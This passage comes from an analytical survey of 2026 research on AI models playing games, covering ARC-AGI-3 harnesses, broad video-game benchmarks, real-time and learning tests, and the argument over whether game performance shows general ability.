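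OpenAI changed both settings at once, so its test can't show which one mattered. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) examined what caused the 63-point gap between the two official harnesses, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to write notes to itself, closed 86% of the gap without retaining any private reasoning. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and adding retained reasoning closed the rest. The model played each game only once per configuration, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, but it clearly had more than one way to remember what it needed.

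Lencevicius also tested memory alone. In 200 short episodes, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early and had to use it later to choose among ten options. It was always right when it had its full history, or when its history was shortened but it could look the fact up again. With a shortened history and no way to look the fact up, its accuracy fell to 7.5%, about chance. Hidden rules in ARC-AGI-3 fall between the two shortened-history cases, because the model can often rediscover a rule, but only by taking extra actions, each of which RHAE penalizes.

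### Schema: writing the game as a program

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and two universities, adds much more than memory. It has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do, much like the code world models for board games, but the model isn't given the rules.

The model plays a few exploratory moves and writes its best guess at the game's rules as a program. The harness then runs the program on every move recorded so far and reports where its predictions were wrong. In one level of a game called LS20, the program got 138 of 139 moves right. It had predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The model added a rule for the colour change, and the program then reproduced all 139 moves.

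Once the program fits the record, it can serve as a simulator. A standard search inside it found a 15-step solution to that level without using any actions in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming harness, and 99.2% in Schema. With Schema, it finished all 25 games, up from 14, and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort rose from 62.3% to 96.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 45.4% to 86.1%. All of these models had scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official Standard harness, so a general programming harness with notes and code had already raised scores considerably.

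To see which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time, using Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No automatic check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No built-in search | 59.2% |
| Notes in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The last row is a little surprising, since stopping when something unexpected happens seems like the least clever part of the system. In one LS20 level, the version without this feature assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that they were not, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

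Earlier figures for Schema need more care. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% for Claude models in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Opus 4.8 played every game first. Fable 5 then replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 had scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score. The figure therefore combines results from two models and includes second attempts at some games. The September paper reports each model separately.

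### AVO and its 30% baseline

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its harness AVO, running Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games and completed all 183 levels. AVO is a programming agent with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It was not designed around these games, since NVIDIA first used it to speed up low-level code for its chips, then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3 by changing its tools and how it was evaluated.

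NVIDIA describes the result as raising Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% appears to be Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, while AVO played the easier public ones, so some of the 70 points come from the change of test set. It's hard to say how many without a score for Opus 5 on the public games in the Standard harness.

### Did the harness supply the ability?

Constantin's headline attributes Astra's score to a harness rather than the model. OpenAI's account of its July test suggests instead that the model could play all along, but the Standard harness kept making it lose earlier information.

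The second reading is much more convincing for the Provider Adapter. The adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning and summaries of its play. It contains no game rules, route finder or advice on how to explore, so if the reasoning or summaries include a correct rule, the model worked it out. People in the testing centre could also remember their own thoughts, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer.

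Memory also gives little help to a model that can't work out the games. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public set, while GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private one. Under the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. That harness may have changed slightly, because by late September its prompt invited models to include anything they wanted to carry forward, and the prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3* lacks that sentence. Lencevicius's result suggests that such an invitation can matter a good deal, but it can hardly explain an 80-point rise, since models could already carry their replies forward in the spring.

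Schema also contains no rules of the games, but its designers chose a method of investigation, built the tools for it and had the harness enforce part of it. Fable 5 could run programs in Claude Code, so it could have written its own simulator and search there, but it scored about 40 points lower than in Schema. Schema therefore supplied something that the model did not reliably produce on its own. The human testers had neither an exact record of every move nor a search program, so the 99.2% score in Schema is less directly comparable with human performance than Astra's 99.9% with the adapter.

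Later models seem to need less of this. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of a game, though the harness contained no instructions to do either. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, the text games with hidden rules. At medium effort it won 11 games in the basic harness and 19 in Schema, but at maximum effort it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 in Schema.

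An early experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* also fits a mixed answer. Researchers developed harnesses using three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and the foundation then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University, which let the model search its history with code, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation took this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three games either, so the harness carried over to at least one unseen game, and Opus 4.6 must have had more ability than its official score suggested.

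As with Tidewalk, the pass mark determines whether a model depends on its harness. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort does not need the adapter at a pass mark of 50%, but at 90% it needs the adapter for memory, which is general help. It does not need software made for one game at either mark.

### Did the models train on these games?

The public games have been online since March 2026, so a model trained after that may have seen them. *ARC-AGI-3* says that scores on them will never appear on the official leaderboard. To show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

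A model's training cutoff, the date when its main training data stops, helps show whether it could have trained on the public games. Zeng and colleagues list cutoffs of January 2026 for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all before ARC-AGI-3's full release. Training on the games can therefore explain little of these models' scores in Schema, although three games had been public since a preview competition in July 2025. Opus 5's cutoff is May 2026, so its 100% in AVO is weaker evidence that a model can do well without such training. The designers of both harnesses could also look at the public games while they worked.

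GPT-6 Astra's official scores come from unpublished, semi-private games. The games could still leak, because ARC Prize has to send every screen to the developer's servers to test a model, and the foundation acknowledges a small risk. But Astra's score at medium effort fell from 98.4% to 38.6% without the adapter, which is evidence against a leak. A model that had memorized solutions should have done well with or without the adapter, since it would have had little to discover or remember.

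Training on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could train a model on puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests. The model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that a Gemini 3 model used the tests' private number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The same method would also suit ARC-AGI-3 games, because a program can check whether a level has been won.

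The official scores fit this suspicion without confirming it. In Zeng and colleagues' table of results up to September, no model with a cutoff before the March release scored above 7.8% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness. The two with later cutoffs, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.2% and 62.7%, but they were also the newest models and better at most other things. Fable 5 and Sol are some evidence against the suspicion, because they could work out nearly all the public games in Schema despite their earlier cutoffs. Their developers could have built imitations from the 2025 preview, but they had only three games to imitate.

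Training on imitations would be practice on similar games rather than task-specific training in the strict sense. The foundation tried to limit the benefit of such training by giving the secret games different mechanics from the public ones. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing sceptic about language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

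### What the offline entries disclose

The foundation's competition on the website Kaggle gives a better view of how people prepared their systems, because winners must publish their code. Entries run for nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, and play games the entrants have never seen. No screen of these games goes to an AI company, so leakage is much less of a concern than with the semi-private set.

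The Duck, from the company Tufa Labs, won the first milestone prize in June. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The game state becomes variables, and the model reasons, runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. According to Lencevicius, it also carries a structured note from turn to turn with its current beliefs about the world, the goal and the actions, and all three winners of the second milestone built on the Duck. Tufa Labs later won the final with 72.56%, Faisal reports.

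The same company had won the preview competition in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. That system was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it explored as much as it could to find a win by chance. The later entry instead started from a language model that could write programs. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different.

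*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the fullest account of training. Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which he compressed to fit on the single processor. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short sequences of actions and saves what it learns in files, including the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games. The system had no weights trained on the test games or separate network trained to explore.

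The entry involved some specialized preparation. In one of Frieder's selected submissions, the system switched after six hours to weights that he had trained further by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent at work. He credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. The whole system was also built for ARC games, which the foundation counts as a form of overfitting even when the design doesn't target a particular game.

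Entrants can document only what they added, and Qwen might have learned from ARC-like puzzles before Frieder used it. His entry still shows that a model can do well on hidden games without training on them, using a single processor and far less computing power than the frontier models use.

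## Tests on many ordinary and newly made video games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 all come from one studio, use the same coloured grid and are turn-based. The games people play for fun vary much more. Many run in real time, and the player may have to dodge, aim, run a shop or follow a story. Three tests from 2026 sample large numbers of these games. Models did badly on all three, though none of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

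### A hundred games from the app charts

For AI GameStore (February 2026), Ying and colleagues looked for games that people already enjoy. They started with the Apple App Store's top 100 in five categories and 15 countries, or 7,500 chart entries, and added 500 independent games from the PC game store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and a rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which would work as short browser games that have a score and don't require special knowledge, such as the rules of poker. This left 100 games.

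Copyright rules out using the originals in a public test, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. Automated tests caught bugs. A researcher then played each game and told the model what to fix, repeating this 4.7 times on average. Each game took about half an hour to make. People who compared clips of the copies and the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. The team keeps 90 of the 100 games private.

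Seven models, all from 2025, played each game three times. They were Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. The prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes. The game paused for the model only once a second, so the model could not react to anything that happened between pauses.

The paper's abstract puts the best models below 10% of the human average on most games. Measured against the human median, the best model averaged 8.5%, but that doesn't describe how it did in a typical game. On 30 to 40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the median, and on most of the others they scored between 10% and 30%. Ying and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root, after raising any score below 1 to 1.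 Suppose a model scores 25 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35. Its geometric mean is

25^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 8.1

while its ordinary average is 16.6. The low figure therefore owes a lot to the third or so of the games where models got nowhere.

Three people rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities. Models scored lowest on games that need memory, planning and learning how the game works. They did about as badly on games that need little quick coordination, such as puzzles, so being unable to react within a second probably explains only a small part of the gap.

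### Famous browser games and obscure home-made ones

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, tested slightly newer models in April on 34 browser games. Many of these are famous, including Tetris, Pac-Man, Minesweeper, Flappy Bird and Wordle. The test has 170 tasks, each with a target and a limit of 100 actions. The prompt explains the rules and controls, and the game pauses while the model thinks. A program reads the result from the game's internal data and works out

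progress = (best score reached − starting score) ÷ (target − starting score)

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. If the task is to collect 20 coins and the model collects 8, its progress is 40%, but the task counts as failed. The novice was one person who had never seen the games, and the expert was one person who had studied the rules and practised the controls.

| Type of game | Best model for that type | Novice | Expert |
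|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 11.4% | 45.7% | 65.7% |
| Platform | 25.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Puzzle | 28.6% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Running | 32.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Simulation | 15.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| All tasks (best single model) | 21.2% | 55.3% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, made 41.9% progress on average, compared with 64.1% for the novice. It got about two thirds as far as the novice but finished fewer than half as many tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were close behind Gemini.

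Some models played the games in two ways, by giving exact key presses and mouse positions and by choosing from named actions such as "jump". The method made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.4% of tasks with key presses and mouse positions and 20.6% with named actions, so clumsy use of the mouse and keyboard was not its main problem.

Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, used far more games, most of them obscure. Their October 2026 test, PlaySuite, has 5,734 games by independent developers, 5,630 from the website itch.io and 104 from PyWeek, a game-writing contest. They tested fourteen open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), none with more than about 30 billion weights. The prompt includes the developer's instructions if there are any; otherwise the model has to find the controls by trial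 and error.

The games have no common scoring system, so another model, Qwen3.5-9B, graded a video of each run from 0 to 4. A run gets 1 if the player is visibly in control, 2 for raising the score or reaching a new area, 3 for doing both or completing an intermediate objective, and 4 for finishing the game. The best average on the itch.io games was 1.02, by Gemma 4 26B with its last three interactions in the prompt. With no history in the prompt, the best was 0.84, by Qwen3-Omni, which reached grade 2 or higher in 19.5% of its runs. So these models usually showed some control of the game but rarely got much further.

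The grades are approximate. Qwen3.5-9B came within one grade of a human judge 90.4% of the time, and two human judges came within one grade of each other 93.0% of the time. Agreement within one grade is a lenient standard because most runs deserve a 0 or a 1.

Puzzle games were among the models' better game types in GameWorld but among their worst in PlaySuite, where only 10.0% of runs reached grade 2. GameWorld's puzzles include 2048, Minesweeper, Tetris and Wordle. People have written a lot about these games, and training on that text may have helped the models. But the two tests used different models and measured progress differently, so the contrast is weak evidence that models depend on such training.

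PlaySuite is large enough to show how much a ranking depends on the choice of games. Random samples of 50 games put the fourteen models in roughly the right order but identified the correct leader only 49% of the time. The order of the top few models in AI GameStore or GameWorld therefore means little.

No AI GameStore results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 seem to have appeared by early December 2026. GameWorld's results only include models up to early 2026, and PlaySuite's include no frontier models. Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100% between March and December, so the low scores on AI GameStore, GameWorld and PlaySuite are a poor guide to what the latest models could do.

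### Separating slow responses, misread screens and unknown rules

VideoGameBench, an earlier test with 23 games, lets the game run while the model thinks. A model that fails may have been too slow, misread the screen or failed to understand the game. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time.

Two studies from October 2026 varied the game's clock. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, used 100 small games that they could run live, slow down or pause. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, used 20 games and 30 web tasks. Battleday and colleagues instead gave the model the rules of the text games in DiG-bench.

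| Change | Model | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game pauses while the model thinks | GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 75% | Aggarwal and Welleck |
| Game pauses while the model thinks | GPT-6 Luna | 6.0% | 29.8% | Aggarwal and Welleck |
| Game or website pauses while the model thinks | Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 70% | Tang and colleagues |
| Simpler controls, game already paused | GPT-6 Luna | 29.8% | 33.2% | Aggarwal and Welleck |
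| Model receives the rules, game runs live | GPT-6 Luna | 11.3% | 16.2% | Aggarwal and Welleck |
| Model receives the rules of 70 text games | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 games | 69 games | Battleday and colleagues |

(The figures for Luna, a much cheaper model than Astra, cover all five difficulty levels. Astra's cover only the hardest. The test of giving Luna the rules used only games with unfamiliar controls.)

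Slow responses were the main problem for GPT-6 Astra. In one game, the player has to type a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, and models often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. When the researchers slowed the games down, Astra's pass rate rose from 9% at normal speed to 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. Extra reasoning helped only when there was time for it. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass rate from 58% to 75% on paused games, but barely changed it from 8% on live games.

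These games were designed to penalize slow players, so the drop would be smaller in most ordinary games. They are hard for people too. One author tried 20 of them live, seeing each for the first time, and passed nine.

Astra did better on live games when it could run code. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys in the picture and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, which raised its pass rate from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote these scripts itself, so they don't count as a game-specific harness.

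A model can be slow because its servers are slow or because it writes a lot before acting. Tang and colleagues separated these causes by advancing the game clock one second for every 64 tokens the model produced. A model that writes 640 tokens before it moves acts ten seconds late, however fast its servers are. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks on this clock, compared with 14% in real time and 70% when the game was paused. Long reasoning therefore accounts for more of the loss than slow servers, though both contribute.

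Being fast isn't enough, though. Jev 1.13, a model built for quick decisions, responds in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra. On the games alone, people completed 72.0% in real time, while the best model completed 31.7%.

How much slowness hurts a model also depends on the game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a test that pauses the game while the model thinks, then advances it by however long the model took. All four models did worse on a monster-shooting game, which needs constant aiming, and GPT-5.5 dropped the most. In a building game, the delay mainly left less time for actions.

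Weak models have little progress to lose when a game doesn't pause while they choose an action. In the live version of GameWorld, the larger of two Qwen models took more than six seconds per action and still made 33.2% progress, slightly more than its 31.4% in the paused version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the live version gives a slow model more playing time for the same number of actions, but speed was clearly not this model's main problem.

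The effect of **misreading the screen** is harder to isolate, although mistakes are easy to find in recordings. In one PlaySuite run, Gemma 3 correctly located a spike and a blue slime but put a coin on the wrong side of the screen. It then kept pressing the D key, although the instructions said to use the arrow keys and D was having no effect. Correcting the first mistake would not have fixed the second, so a list of errors doesn't show how much better a model would play if it saw perfectly.

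Battleday and colleagues removed the images from five public ARC-AGI-3 games by rewriting the games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro then completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people take. In March, soon after this model came out, no frontier model scored above 0.5% on the official test.

This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the grid rather than the rules, but the conversion also changed other things. Whoever rewrites a game has to decide which objects matter, and a player given the grid must work that out as part of the game. The text version also let Gemini keep its earlier reasoning, unlike the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. In addition, the five games came from the easier public set.

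GVGAI-LLM, a 2025 test that Togelius co-wrote, presents newly written arcade games as rows of text characters. Even in this format, models made basic errors about where things were.

Not knowing the rules was the main obstacle in DiG-bench, which uses short text games without time pressure. Given the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only one game, and it completed seven of that game's eight levels. It also almost stopped using the practice mode, since there was little left to discover. Agent software made for programming did not help models discover the rules in the two cases where Battleday and colleagues could compare directly. But Zeng and colleagues later found that their harness, Schema, did help GPT-6 Astra, which also lost fewer lives with it.

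Luna gained much less from knowing the rules because its games still ran in real time. Even with the game paused, it failed about 70% of the time. This suggests that a weaker model often still fails for another reason after one problem is fixed, while the strongest models are limited mostly by speed.

### Do agents get better with repeated play?

*Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of learning. Its 20 games are turn-based and use only text, so neither speed nor vision matters much. The researchers wrote them with hidden rules that are new or go against common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not.

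An agent plays each game for five rounds, or ten for the five hardest games, and its weights never change. The researchers ran three separate trials of every game and scaled the scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result. To measure learning, they subtracted the average score in the first few rounds from the average in the last few. If an agent scores 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70 over five rounds, its gain is the average of 60 and 70 minus the average of 20 and 30, or 40 points.

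Most of the agents used OpenCode, a general programming harness that lets a model run code and keep files. Others in the table used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or a simpler program that only prompts the model for one action at a time.

| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
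| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, simple program, full record of earlier rounds | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, simple program, no record of earlier rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
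| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The agents do improve, and the two rows for the simple program show that the improvement comes from experience. The rows differ only in whether Claude Opus 5 could see what had happened in earlier rounds, and without that record it did slightly worse over time.

The harness matters almost as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher in its best rounds with Codex than with OpenCode, which put it level with Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode. The researchers attribute the gain to companies training their models to work in their own harnesses, which is plausible, but they did not test it. All three harnesses are general-purpose and contain no information about the games.

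The researchers also compared ways of carrying experience from one round to the next. With the model Kimi K3, a complete record of past play worked better than any method that condensed it into lessons. Such lessons can turn a guess into a rule. In a game about making gems, Claude Opus 5 tried to combine jade with opal and failed. Its summary then included a rule against combining gems of the two higher levels, which excluded a combination that would have worked.

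The advantage of complete records is less clear for other models. Across three models, complete records gave the best average scores and the largest gains, but a method that writes short reflections gave slightly better peak scores. With Claude Opus 5, two of the methods that rewrite experience beat the complete record in their best rounds.

**People** come out ahead in the paper's summary, which reports that the top human players reached higher peaks than any agent. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers picked the best student in each one afterwards. The resulting "player" with 84.3 points is a combination of different people, and the agents had no such selection, since their scores are averages over three trials. The average student scored 43.6, lower than every agent in OpenCode except GPT-5 mini, and also gained less than most of them. (The students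 could not write code, which helped agents in some of the games.)

People may still explore more than AI agents. The researchers compared the top three students in each game with Claude Opus 5 agents using six memory methods. The students repeated themselves less from one round to the next, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After doing worse than in the previous round, students reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time and agents 22%.

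The second difference is weak evidence because it rests on only 39 human setbacks, and choosing students for their highest scores favours those who recovered well. But the logs contain clear cases of agents giving up too early. In one run of the gem game, Claude Opus 5 concluded after a few failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and then repeated its earlier recipes.

Agents also failed to use rules they had learned. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 could state which guests must not stay in which rooms. But it still gave each guest the first safe room, which left no safe room for a later arrival.

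Finally, the researchers tested transfer. In half of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change every round while the rules stay the same. The researchers compared how fast agents improved in these games, in points per round, with how fast they improved when the same version repeated.

| Agent | Same version every round | New version every round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
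| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Opus 5 kept most of its learning speed, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than half. A possible reason, based on the logs, is that Claude Opus 5 learned which traits go with which preferences in the office game and applied this to new bosses, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 mini kept serving whatever was first on the menu, even after the menu changed.

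This is transfer between versions of one game, much like the new levels of CoinRun. An agent starts each game with no experience of the other 19, so the test doesn't show whether learning ten strange games helps it learn an eleventh faster.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based adventure, up to 30 times each. They had the rulebook, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes. Their scores did not clearly improve and stayed far below one expert player's 20 out of 21 objectives.

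The game gives a player "fatigue" for leaving threats alone, and a day ends when too much fatigue builds up. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 points per round. The models also experimented little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and every model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games.

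The two studies' results may differ partly because Learn2Play Bench includes newer models. The harness is a less likely reason, because Epoch AI also tried Claude Code and Codex informally and saw no significant gain. The studies also test different kinds of learning. Finding one hidden rule in Learn2Play Bench can raise the score at once, while players of Earthborne Rangers know the rules from the start and have to develop judgement about hundreds of small decisions over a game that takes people two to four hours.

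Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI later reported a larger gain from a guide with more specific step-by-step instructions, so these models could follow good advice more easily than they could learn the same things by playing.

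## Whether broad training amounts to general ability

In the second half of 2026, some language models completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, while others got no better at Earthborne Rangers after as many as 30 practice games. People can cite the first result as evidence that these models have general ability and the second as evidence against it, but either way they need an argument that connects playing games to general ability.

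### The argument from unfamiliar games

Julian Togelius, Graham Todd, Sam Earle and Georgios Yannakakis offer one in a position paper, *What can we learn about AGI from game AI?* Togelius announced it on February 24, 2026, on a mailing list for game researchers, Google Groups' *Computational Intelligence and Games*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with about the breadth of human ability.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

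1. A system with general ability can learn new tasks about as fast as people do.
2. Developers trained each of the famous game winners for the one game it won.
3. Language models fail at games they have not seen, unless engineers build software for the particular game.
4. So none of these systems has general ability.

The paper also proposes a test, quoted in Popular Science. A system should be able to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store with no prior training on them and no more playing time than a person would need. Togelius and his colleagues call this a challenge that "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

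The second half of that remark is now debatable. Google DeepMind (2026) described its SIMA project as an attempt to build AI that can interact with any game world as a person would. But SIMA 2 receives its goals as instructions, which makes its task easier than a new player's.

Nobody appears to have run the Steam test by early December 2026, and its wording is ambiguous. In many popular Steam games, people compete against each other, so "able to play" could mean anything from finishing a match to winning most of them. Choosing games by popularity also conflicts with the rule against earlier training, because guides and videos for a popular game soon appear online. A tester would have to wait for hits released after the model's training ended. At 30 hours a game, one attempt at all 100 would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days of continuous play.

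vjeux, a programmer, has offered $10,000 for something much smaller. An AI has to beat a single Steam game, Gambonanza, on its own and with no prior knowledge. vjeux beat it in about two hours, playing casually.

### Learning speed as the measure of general ability

Chollet defines general ability by learning speed, but other definitions are possible. Scientific American describes a proposed "Gardner test", in which a system has to play well under any new set of rules and fails if it breaks even one of them. People would do badly at this, since beginners often break the rules of a board game. CadiaPlayer, the 2007 program that received each game's rules just before play, would at least never make an illegal move. So a system can be ahead of people by one reasonable standard and far behind by another.

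Learning speed also depends on the kind of task. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model quickly learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material, yet language models at the time were very bad at unfamiliar video games.

"About as fast as people" therefore means little without a list of tasks. Togelius and his colleagues choose games because together they require many abilities, including spatial reasoning, planning and social intuition. In an interview in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gives another reason to use games. He argues that reality is interactive, so a test of fixed questions can't capture intelligence properly.

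But popular games also suit people unusually well. The position paper describes well-designed games as "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Designers watch people play and change whatever confuses them, and a top-100 list keeps only the games that survived this process and sold well. A system that learns very differently from people could fail these games and still learn many other things quickly. One reply is that offices, software and roads are tailored to people as well, so an AI that can't cope with tasks designed for people will have trouble outside games too. That seems to me a good reason to care about the test, though it makes it a test of human-like ability more than of general ability.

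The Atari, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems all fit the premise about the famous winners. But that premise concerns their weights and doesn't show that their learning methods were task-specific, several of which worked on dozens of games.

### The claim about unseen games has a date

The claim that language models fail at unseen games was well supported when the position paper appeared. In AI GameStore, from the same month, the best models performed far worse than people. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius as saying "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them" after he updated an older game test for language models.

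*Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models in February on Zork, a text adventure from 1977. The models did poorly, in some cases even with extended thinking switched on. Poor vision, slow replies and unfamiliarity with the game can't explain the result, because Zork has no pictures, sets no time limit on moves and has many published solutions.

General AI systems no longer depend on task-specific training to play turn-based puzzle games. The clearest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, whose secret games are new to the models. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all of them with a harness that provided only memory.

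NetHack bears on the other half of the premise, which concerns software that engineers build for one game. On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won the game on a public server after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. As far as Kenny (2026) could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for the tedious parts and files for memory. Kenny, who had believed in January that a win would take a meticulously handcrafted harness, neither wrote nor read any of the code.

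So the harness was specific to NetHack, but no engineer had built it. People have written about NetHack for decades, and Astra could consult outside material during play, including the game's source code, so this was not a test on an unseen game. The run is evidence that the strongest models can do the engineers' part of the work, but it provides little evidence of how they would manage without any information about the game.

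The premise may well still hold for the games on the Steam list. Most are far longer than an ARC-AGI-3 level, many run in real time, and there seem to be no published results on them for the late-2026 models.

### Slow replies and missing ability

Slow replies account for many failures at real-time games, as the tests with paused clocks showed. Luo and colleagues report another such test, in which the model reads a text description of the situation, so it can't misread a screen. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a faster decision model in five of six types of game when the games were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 for progress, while the faster model averaged 13.51.

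That is a very poor score, but it is weak evidence about learning. A chess grandmaster who had to send every move by post would lose every blitz game on time, however well they played. Showing that such a model lacks general ability would require evidence from games that pause while it chooses a move.

Such evidence exists, and it suggests that the models are weaker than the speed argument implies. Earthborne Rangers has no time pressure, and the models had its rulebook, but they still performed far below one expert. Rada and Lisý found that models failed even at tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, and concluded in August that language models were still unreliable in such simple games. Both studies used models from before September, so newer models may have overcome some of this weakness.

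Fixing the speed problem can also bring back game-specific training. In one common design, a slow language model makes the plans and a small, fast network chooses the key presses. Luo and colleagues describe TaskFrame, an agent of this type that killed its target in 51% of Minecraft fights on average, compared with 31% for an earlier agent. For Minecraft, the fast network has usually been trained on recordings of the game. An agent like this could pass part of the Steam test without refuting Togelius's point about task-specific training.

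### Programming as a well-behaved game

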